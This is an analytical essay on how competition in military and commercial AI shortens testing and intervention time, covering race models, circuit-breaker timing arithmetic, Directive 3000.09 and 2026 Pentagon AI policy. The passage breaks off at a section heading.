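# Races to deploy AI in war and business, and whether circuit breakers can contain the harm

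## What races do to checking, and what a circuit breaker is

Companies and armed forces that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have something to gain from using them before their rivals do. The first firm to release a product may keep the customers, and the first army to field a faster targeting system may have the advantage in the next fight. Checking a system for faults takes time, during which rivals keep working. Each time a rival advances, another month of checks therefore carries a greater risk of falling behind, even though the system is no safer than before.

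Surveys of AI risk list this problem as "competitive dynamics". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts scored risks and could revise their scores after reading one another's comments, defines it as a race between developers or states whose haste raises the risk that they release unsafe and error-prone systems. In one comment, an expert predicted that market pressure would push firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harm was probable. In another, an expert predicted that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because of the backlash that would follow. Companies also acknowledge the pressure, at least on other companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the information-services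 firm Wolters Kluwer as saying that vendors may be tempted to skip steps to stay competitive. A vendor's remark about unnamed other vendors is weak evidence that any of them have skipped steps, and expert opinion is not much stronger evidence.

### Testing time and the intervention window

Speed shortens two periods, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. The first is testing time, which a developer or an army spends checking a system before using it. The second is the intervention window, the time between the first sign that a running system is going wrong and irreversible harm. A company cuts testing time when it releases a product in March that it had planned to test until June. It cuts the intervention window when it lets the product act faster, gives it wider permissions, or stops requiring a person to approve each action.

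Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, divides control over machines along nearly the same line. An operator keeps control of an autonomous system, Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, partly by predicting what the system will do and where it will fail, and partly by correcting it once it has failed. Testing serves the prediction. The correction depends on how much damage the system can do before a person steps in, which Scharre calls its damage potential. He defines risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences, so a rough formula for the expected harm is:

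expected harm ≈ probability of failure × loss per failure

More testing lowers the first factor. A circuit breaker, if it works, lowers the second, and it leaves the first where it was.

Testing removes most software errors, but not all. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases where developers tested rigorously. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the rigorous rate would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. These estimates come from a 2004 programming handbook, though, and we can't tell from a count how many of the errors matter. A serious error appeared when eight F-22 fighters made their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the fault, even though everybody knew where the date line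 was. So there is still a case for a second defence that works on failures nobody foresaw.

The two defences are not fully independent, because a circuit breaker can have faults too. A firm that rushes its product to market may also rush the breaker, in which case the shorter testing time makes faults more likely in both.

Both effects are risks even if "race" is the wrong word. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that there is no AI arms race, but still lists both as risks of military competition: warfare may accelerate and slip from human control, and the perception of an arms race may lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

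### The parts of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker, in the sense that matters here, is a mechanism that halts or slows a system automatically when a measured quantity passes a set limit. The name comes from the household device that cuts the current when too much of it flows. Stock exchanges took it over for automatic trading halts, which American regulators extended after the flash crash of 2010, a fall in share prices that lasted minutes. Battlefields have no such device, as Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) points out in warning of a "flash war", a conflict that machines escalate faster than people can stop it. (AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for a model-training technique, which Longterm Wiki's *Circuit Breakers / Inference Interventions* lists as "representation rerouting" and which is a different thing.)

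Any breaker has a sensor, a rule, an actuator and conditions for restart. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes one for a controlled market in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little human direction, deal with one another. The sensor would track signs such as price volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource. The rule would trigger the breaker when a reading reaches a set threshold. The actuator would work in steps, first raising the cost of transactions or limiting how many requests the fastest agents can send, and finally pausing all non-essential activity. The system would resume full operation only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained.

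Much of what is called monitoring can detect a problem but cannot stop the system automatically. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, describes "real-time failure detection" for AI agents as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. Only monitoring that halts the agent is a circuit breaker, because a referral is an alarm that stops the agent only if someone responds.

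A person who has to stop a system needs a kill switch, a means of shutting it down on their order, but writers use the term loosely. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts the automatic shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants as kill switches. USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* uses the term for any guardrail that could stop an agent from taking unwanted action. Trade writers sometimes sort the devices by how much they stop. In TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a hard stop ends the whole agent, while a circuit breaker can stop just the part that has malfunctioned. For timing, the useful distinction is whether a person has to decide before anything stops, because that decision is often the slowest step.

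Most of the difficulty is in setting the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false trips, which are halts when nothing was wrong, but allows more damage before each genuine halt. False trips can be expensive where a business has come to rely on the system. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio, in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns of disruption and economic harm from a switch that operates too aggressively or without clear standards. He was talking about cutting off a whole model, which is among the most drastic options. A breaker that only slows one agent does much less harm when it trips falsely, so its designer can set a lower threshold.

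A halt is useful only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. Under IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the purpose of a plant's safety system is to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process. A nuclear reactor can reach one quickly by automatically dropping its control rods into the core, although Scharre notes that Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed the limits of that protection. An airliner in mid-air has no equivalent, so when its automation fails, a pilot may have to fly it for some time before it is safe. An AI agent in an office is often easy to halt safely, but not always. In a hypothetical example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent sends a payment instruction to another system, somebody stops the agent, and the payment still goes through.

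### The timing condition

Whether a breaker contains harm is largely a matter of arithmetic. Three things have to happen after a system starts to go wrong: something must detect the fault, someone or something must decide to act, and the system must actually stop. As a first approximation:

loss before the halt ≈ rate of loss × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

The breaker contains the harm only if:

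detection time + decision time + stopping time < intervention window

Suppose a company's automated purchasing system starts placing bad orders and loses $2 million a minute. The monitoring software takes 3 minutes to detect the problem, the manager on duty takes 10 minutes to decide on a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 2 minutes. The company loses 15 × $2 million, or $30 million. If it lets software decide in negligible time, the losses last 5 minutes and total $10 million.

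The steady rate is a simplification. Faults that spread from one system to the next get worse as they go, so the last minutes cost far more than the first. In the last column below, the rate also starts at $2 million a minute but doubles every 5 minutes.

| Who decides | Time to halt | Loss at a steady rate | Loss if the rate doubles every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 15 minutes | $30 million | about $101 million |
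| Software | 5 minutes | $10 million | about $14 million |

Automating the decision cuts the loss to a third in one column and to a seventh in the other. But neither arrangement would prevent harm that became irreversible after one minute, as it would if the orders were final and the suppliers shipped at once. Detection alone takes 3 minutes. The company would need a much faster sensor, a limit on what the system may order, or more testing before it switched the system on.

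The manager's 10 minutes also give someone a chance to notice that the alarm is false. At the steady rate, automation saves $20 million for each real fault. If a false trip costs $1 million in lost business, that saving disappears once removing the manager adds 20 false trips for every real fault. A company with rare faults and a sensor prone to false alarms could reasonably keep the manager.

Engineers in other industries have worked with this condition under other names. They call the window "process safety time". *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, measures it from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic shutdowns, starts the clock at the trip point instead, because the moment of the original failure may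 be impossible to determine. He requires the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final element (a valve, say) to add up to less than the process safety time, after a deduction for inaccuracy in the trip setting. A high threshold does damage under either convention, because it lengthens detection if the clock starts at the first sign of trouble and shortens the window if the clock starts at the trip.

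Dearden also examines a rule of thumb that a shutdown should use less than half the time available. The margin allows for equipment slowing with age, as valves stick and sensors foul. A shutdown that takes half the available time when new can slow by about 7 percent a year, compounding, and still just finish in time after ten years. Competition can also use up this margin, because each new version of the guarded system is faster and leaves the breaker less time to act, even if the breaker works as well as it did when installed.

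Each term in the sum is harder to measure for an AI system than for a valve. Even the end of the window can be uncertain. Car makers use an equivalent limit, the shortest time from an electrical or electronic fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when that event begins. That judgement is probably harder for an AI system, because people agree less about what counts as a hazardous event than about what counts as a car crash.

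Decisions take longer when people have more questions to settle. For an order to stop an AI system, Feldgoise and colleagues list where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Settling all of these in ten minutes would be quick. A circuit breaker avoids most of the delay because its designers answered the questions in advance. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and observe that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before people understand the cause. Their paper is conceptual and has no measurements, but its reasoning is enough to support this point. They add that, as in the payment problem, a halt doesn't undo earlier consequences.

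Stopping time runs until the harm stops, which may be well after somebody presses the button. For industrial networks, the OPC Foundation defines *safety function response time* as the worst-case time until the actuators reach their safe state, including when parts of the safety function have failed. Harm from an AI agent may likewise continue after the agent itself stops. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

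### Which evidence bears on which half

Whether rivalry shortens testing time depends on what people do under pressure. Theory can show when competitors would gain by cutting tests, and military and company records can show whether anyone cut them, but only if the organisations recorded it. Experiments can isolate the motive for cutting tests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they were playing a game with no real system at stake.

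Trading halts provide a record of real circuit breakers in use, which helps show whether they contain harm. Case reports on automated systems that someone had to stop give actual times for detection, decision and stopping, though usually for one incident at a time. Engineering designs and laws show how a halt should work, which is weaker evidence than an actual halt. War games are relevant to both races and circuit breakers because they put people under time pressure and let rival machines interact. Agreements between states matter because two armies would each have to stop without a higher authority to order the halt, a problem no trading exchange faces.

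## Theory: why rivals cut testing and hand over decisions

If an untested AI system could cause a disaster that hurts its own developer, it is not obvious why competition would lead the developer to test less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an answer that several later models build on. In their model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, and each team has two numbers. Its capability reflects skill and resources, and the team cannot change it. Its safety level runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team chooses it. Precautions slow the team down, so:

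score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score wins. Its system then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

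The safety level covers every kind of precaution, but testing time is the natural example.

### Two teams, with numbers

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, each knows both figures, and enmity is 0.6. Without a rival, the stronger team would choose complete safety. Against this rival, complete safety would give it a score of −0.1, and the weaker team could win at any safety level below 0.7. The weaker team would cut its precautions to just under that level and win, because winning there is worth almost 0.7 to it, while losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth only 0.4.

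To prevent this, the stronger team lowers its own safety to 0.5, the level at which the weaker team no longer gains by undercutting it. The stronger team's score is then 0.4. To beat that, the weaker team would have to drop below a safety level of 0.2, which makes winning worth at most 0.2. If it loses, its rival succeeds half the time, and each success is worth 0.4 to the weaker team, so losing is also worth 0.2. Since winning would be worth no more than losing, the weaker team stays behind. The stronger team wins and the weaker team builds nothing, but the threat of undercutting has raised the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent.

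When the teams know each other's capabilities, the general rule is:

leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With enmity at 0.6, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent if the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity falls to 0.3, the chance drops from 50 percent to zero. In this model, a race is dangerous when the rivals are nearly level and hostile, but it can be harmless when they are friendly.

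Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table shows the results of their formulas when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
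| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

In the model, teams are always safest when neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or to know both depends on the level of enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and capability runs only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

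These results depend on the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner's precautions matter. Teams also choose only once, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so.

### When luck or learning matters

Winning is rarely so certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let a state with a lower score win by luck:

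chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and 98 percent if m is 20. A state that cuts testing to get 0.2 ahead of an equal rival therefore raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points when m is 1 and by 48 when m is 20. As m approaches zero, states take no risk.

In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40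 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

Their other change is to let the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they would if both sides tested or fielded dangerous systems during the race. Everyone then takes less care, because each side's caution slows only that side but reduces the risk for both.

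*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state chooses in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait, and may learn to use it more safely over time. In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a wider gap. If enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a fair chance of winning with its current capabilities, it gambles on technology it does not understand. Once it catches up, it can achieve the same performance at less risk. The paper compares the lagging state to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits until it has caught up, and the close race is more dangerous. The finding that a close race can be safer depends on assuming that a laggard can win from behind and that knowledge reduces risk. Neither is possible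 in the 2013 model when capabilities are known.

Making a technology safer can also backfire by encouraging rivals to deploy it. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, a leading state and a lagging state with low enmity both always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 22 to 15 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful version again. Economists call this effect risk compensation, and it is a reason to doubt that better tests always reduce accidents. The effect fades when enmity is high, because states then deploy their riskiest systems even without the safety improvement.

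### When regulation or a pause would help

Stricter rules do not help in every race either. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour is more successful. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race with a large final prize, the outcome depends on how p compares with two thresholds.

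When s = 1.5 and everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as fast and each developer keeps them with probability 1 − p. Developers therefore do better if all are unsafe than if all are safe as long as 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or p is below 0.33. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever p is below 0.78. Regulation helps only between these two limits, where developers would be better off if all were safe but still drift towards being unsafe. Above 0.78 they choose safety without regulation, and below 0.33 regulation would slow down progress that was worth the risk.

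That last conclusion depends on whose losses count. Welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to bystanders. A regulator who counted bystanders would want rules at a much lower level of risk. The length of the race matters too. When the final prize is distant and developers live off their earnings along the way, safe developers do better on their own, and in some conditions Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

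People do not follow the incentives this closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a similar game, in which unsafe moves were 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. In the planned test, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. The finding that players who were behind took more risks came from a later, exploratory analysis, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions.

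If players respond to each other's moves, they might also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both face a danger of disaster whenever the leading system is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits out of self-interest for safety research to catch up. At levels of danger in between, either racing or waiting can sustain itself.

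Their formula gives the danger at which two equal firms would do as well by keeping pace with safety research as by racing:

break-even danger = (1 − speed of safety research) × (profit growth from own progress − profit loss from rival's progress)

Suppose safety research advances at 0.6 of the firms' top speed. Suppose also that a year of top-speed progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50 percent, while the same progress by its rival lowers it at a rate of 30 percent. The break-even danger is then (1 − 0.6) × (0.5 − 0.3), or 8 percent a year. If the danger is higher, both firms would gain by slowing down together, but they can still keep racing because neither gains by slowing down alone.

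Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break the pause. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once and cannot react to what they learn.

But neither firm can speed up safety research by spending more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players and also takes the rate of safety learning as given. Such models explain why a developer might slow down to let safety work catch up, but they are less useful for understanding how a developer decides how much to spend on testing.

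*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, applies similar reasoning to states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the 2013 model, a disaster is at worst as bad as losing to a hated rival. The preprint allows for a much worse disaster, and if states believe that racing risks one, each may pause out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and expect a disaster to be less harmful, both race. In some intermediate cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races. The preprint assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of researchers. The outcome depends on what governments believe about the danger, so a government that dismisses the 15 percent estimate would race even if the estimate were correct.

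The number of competitors also matters among companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early when going first is an advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from a rival's mistakes.

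The strength of this pressure is unknown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to estimating it. In its model, three laboratories race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference in risk to the contest for the commercial prize, or 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75. The rest comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the others.

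However, the 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the assumed speed. The calculation shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to produce such a race, but it gives no evidence that real laboratories have that incentive. The other models don't measure the incentive either. They show what competitors would do given certain payoffs, which nobody has observed.

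### Why a faster rival leads an army to delegate

Armies also compete over how quickly their systems act once they are running. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) treats faster operation and weaker human control as the two features of autonomous weapons that affect arms races and stability in a crisis.

Two navies face each other in a narrow strait, and on both sides an officer takes 60 seconds to approve each shot. One navy then allows its ships to fire on incoming missiles automatically, within 5 seconds, perhaps only to protect its crews. The other navy can't inspect the software, so it has to plan for ships that could open fire 55 seconds before its own officers could respond. Its commanders can accept that disadvantage, order officers to fire earlier on weaker evidence, or automate as well. If they automate, the first navy loses its advantage and has a reason to look for more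 checks to remove so that it can fire in less than 5 seconds. By then, both navies have lost most of the time in which a person could have stopped a mistake.

International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, and the other responds. An example with invented numbers illustrates when this dilemma leads both sides to delegate. Suppose each navy sees a 2 percent chance of war in the coming year. In that war, the slower side would lose 100 points and the faster side would gain 100. Each navy that delegates adds a 1 percent chance of an accidental war, in which both navies would lose 150 points.

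Delegating is then worth 2 to a navy in expected terms, whatever its rival does, because it either gains an advantage or removes a disadvantage. But it raises that navy's expected loss from accidents by only 1.5, so both delegate. Their speed advantages cancel out, and each is left with a 2 percent risk of accidental war, an expected loss of 3. Both would have been better off keeping their officers in charge.

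The argument fails if the loss from an accidental war exceeds 200, because the accident risk then outweighs the advantage and each navy keeps its officers in charge. So a military that understands the danger has a reason not to delegate. It has a similar reason to test its weapons, because one that fails in battle or fires on its own side hurts its owner first. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes.

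This objection is serious, but it shows only that haste causes losses. Armies have suffered such losses before. Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, while the US military was rapidly switching to new aircraft. Stafford and colleagues also test a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and their main results still hold. A state can rationally accept losses from its own unreliable weapons if it expects to lose more by waiting.

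Leaders delegated decisions to subordinates long before they could delegate them to computers. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded and communications broke down. As Stafford and colleagues recount, he knew that someone lower down might do something foolish and start an unintended war. He kept the decision secret, so it could not have deterred the Soviet Union. Its only purpose seems to have been to let commanders act faster in a war.

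Speed matters much more in shooting down a missile than in deciding whether to begin a war, so an army could automate its missile defences and leave the larger decisions to people. This separation is harder to maintain if machines threaten the means of retaliation. Stafford and colleagues give the example of an automated system that can find a rival's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the rival might launch them while it still could, and its leaders would have less time to decide even if they had automated nothing themselves.

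### How two safe systems could escalate together

A flash war requires fast systems on both sides that respond to each other in escalating steps. Two systems can escalate this way even if each has passed every test its owner gave it.

Suppose two rival systems each answer a hostile move with one that is 1.2 times as strong. When an owner tests its system with a move of strength 1, the system answers with 1.2, which is firm and limited. The scripted opponent does not react, so the exchange ends there. In a real confrontation, even if the opening move was a sensor error, the rival's system answers the 1.2 with 1.44, and the first system answers that with 1.73. After 20 responses, which take two seconds at ten responses a second, the strength is about 38.

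The exchange grows if the product of the two systems' response multipliers is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If one system answers at 1.2 times what it receives and the other at 0.8 times, the product is 0.96 and the exchange fades. If the other answers at 0.9 times, the product is 1.08 and the exchange grows. An army can measure its own multiplier but not its rival's, which is secret and may change with the next software update. More testing time therefore does little to prevent this kind of failure unless the army can simulate its rival accurately or the two sides share information.

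Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), cited by Stafford and colleagues, compare such a war to a flash crash, in which automated traders set off one another's selling. They expect the danger to be greatest when both sides use automated systems for strategic analysis. Such a system might do harm without firing anything itself, by wrongly reporting that an attack is coming and recommending a first strike. People may have little time to intervene, a point for which Stafford and colleagues cite Altmann and Sauer (2017), among others.

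Designers could break the loop by limiting how strongly a system may respond, or by requiring a person's approval above a certain level. With a limit of 2 in the example, the exchange would stop growing after its fourth response. But the security dilemma gives each side a reason to set its limit high, because a rival that discovered a low limit could safely go beyond it. The spiral leads to war only if the machines have authority to do something irreversible before a person intervenes. Armies that withhold this authority could still have a flash crisis, with ships and aircraft manoeuvring at machine speed, but commanders would have a chance to end it. The main uncertainty in the argument is how much authority armies will hand over, which the theory cannot settle.

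### Whether "arms race" is the right term

In his 2021 article, Scharre objects to the term "arms race" mostly because military spending on AI does not amount to one. He can be right about budgets without affecting the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish races to pile up more of an existing weapon from races to be first with a new technology. A race to pile up weapons shows in spending, but a race to be first may not, since a state can get ahead by skipping tests, which costs nothing at the time and may even save money.

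Arms races and technology races also carry different dangers. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that research on whether arms build-ups cause wars has had mixed results, and the link seems to depend on the kind of build-up. In a technology race, the danger comes from the technology itself, which can fail and cause a disaster even if no one wants to fight.

The models do require a prize for being first and competitors who believe in it. That belief is easy to find in Washington. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. A commander who agrees has a reason to shorten tests whether or not a rival is close behind. Scharre, who rejects the term, also fears that testing will be cut short.

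## Official records: testing time in the military

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It shows how much checking the armed forces expected before their leaders began to press for speed in 2026, which makes it a baseline for later orders.

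### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through test and evaluation, the military's formal process for checking that a system works and is safe before fielding it. Testers must use realistic conditions, including opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If developers change the software later, they must check that its critical safety features still work.

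Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, these officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

The largest exemptions from this review are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised systems that fire only at equipment, not people, to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Those weapons must still be tested, but the reviewing officials no longer check whether the testing was good enough.

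The directive also contains something close to a circuit breaker. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. For example, a drone sent to attack tanks in a ten-kilometre square within 30 minutes would have to do one of these when the time ran out. The sensors are a clock and a navigation system, and the threshold is the edge of the permitted time or area. This protects against a weapon that strays outside its limits, but much less against one that attacks the wrong target within them, as Patriot missile batteries did when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

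Hardly any of these requirements are numerical. Testing must give "sufficient confidence", and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A supervised weapon must give its operator time to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive sets no minimum for that time. It also sets no minimum number of test hours or maximum failure rate. A programme could halve its testing and still comply if the responsible officials remained confident, so the cut might not appear in the paperwork.

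The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters more as AI takes over the work that comes before a shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Until the rules do so, a stand-alone program that recommends targets to a pilot may be exempt from the weapons tests, even if the pilot nearly always accepts its advice.

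### Whether the directive changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of June 5, 2026, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. On September 16, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* still referred to the 2023 directive as the rule in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since then.

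Trump's memorandum could support a looser directive or a stricter one. He told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to supply frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, "without delay". He also required testing, ordered standard test methods within 120 days, and asked for plans for an AI test range if money is available. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update to the directive, and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). The new version did not yet exist, so his letter is evidence of concern in Congress but doesn't show that testing was shortened.

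The memorandum limits who may hold a kill switch. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could influence the outcome of a battle by switching off a system in the middle of it. But a supplier is often well placed to notice when its own model starts to go wrong. Unless the government has agreed in advance to an automatic halt, the supplier has to report the fault and wait for approval, which adds to the decision time.

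### The January strategy

Hegseth had already set out his priorities in an AI strategy memo of January 9, issued under the administration's new name for the Pentagon, the Department of War (2026). His claim that "speed wins" comes from this memo, as does his judgment that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He does not estimate either risk. He also makes no exception for weapons, so the judgment applies to both office chatbots and a planned network of AI agents that would help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

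The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", data sharing, contracting and hiring. A blocker in testing could be a needless delay, such as a six-month wait for an available test range, or it could be the test itself. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board appears to have the authority to waive its requirements, although the strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver process.

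Hegseth also wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying models. If a supplier released a new model every three months and the army needed four months to test a planning tool on each one, the tool would always be at least one model behind. To meet the target, the army would have to finish its tests in a month or test only what had changed.

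Testing only the changes works reasonably well for ordinary software, because engineers can see which lines are different. It works less well when a supplier replaces the whole model, since the new one may behave differently on tasks that the old one passed. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the inputs of statistical AI systems can produce substantially different outputs. Hegseth, however, argues that newer models are more robust. If he is right, keeping an old model in service while testers examine its successor also carries a safety risk.

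Managers also respond to what their superiors measure. The strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle time for seven leading projects, and a ranking of many others by speed and impact. It includes no similar measure of tests completed or faults found. A manager who falls behind in the ranking can therefore catch up by shortening tests, without the ranking showing that this happened.

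Despite this pressure, checks remain in some places. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued rules for AI-written software, effective September 8. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, such code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any change to functions that affect safety. The rules also promote faster software delivery, so at least one office has tried to gain speed without giving up tests.

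### Shorter time to intervene

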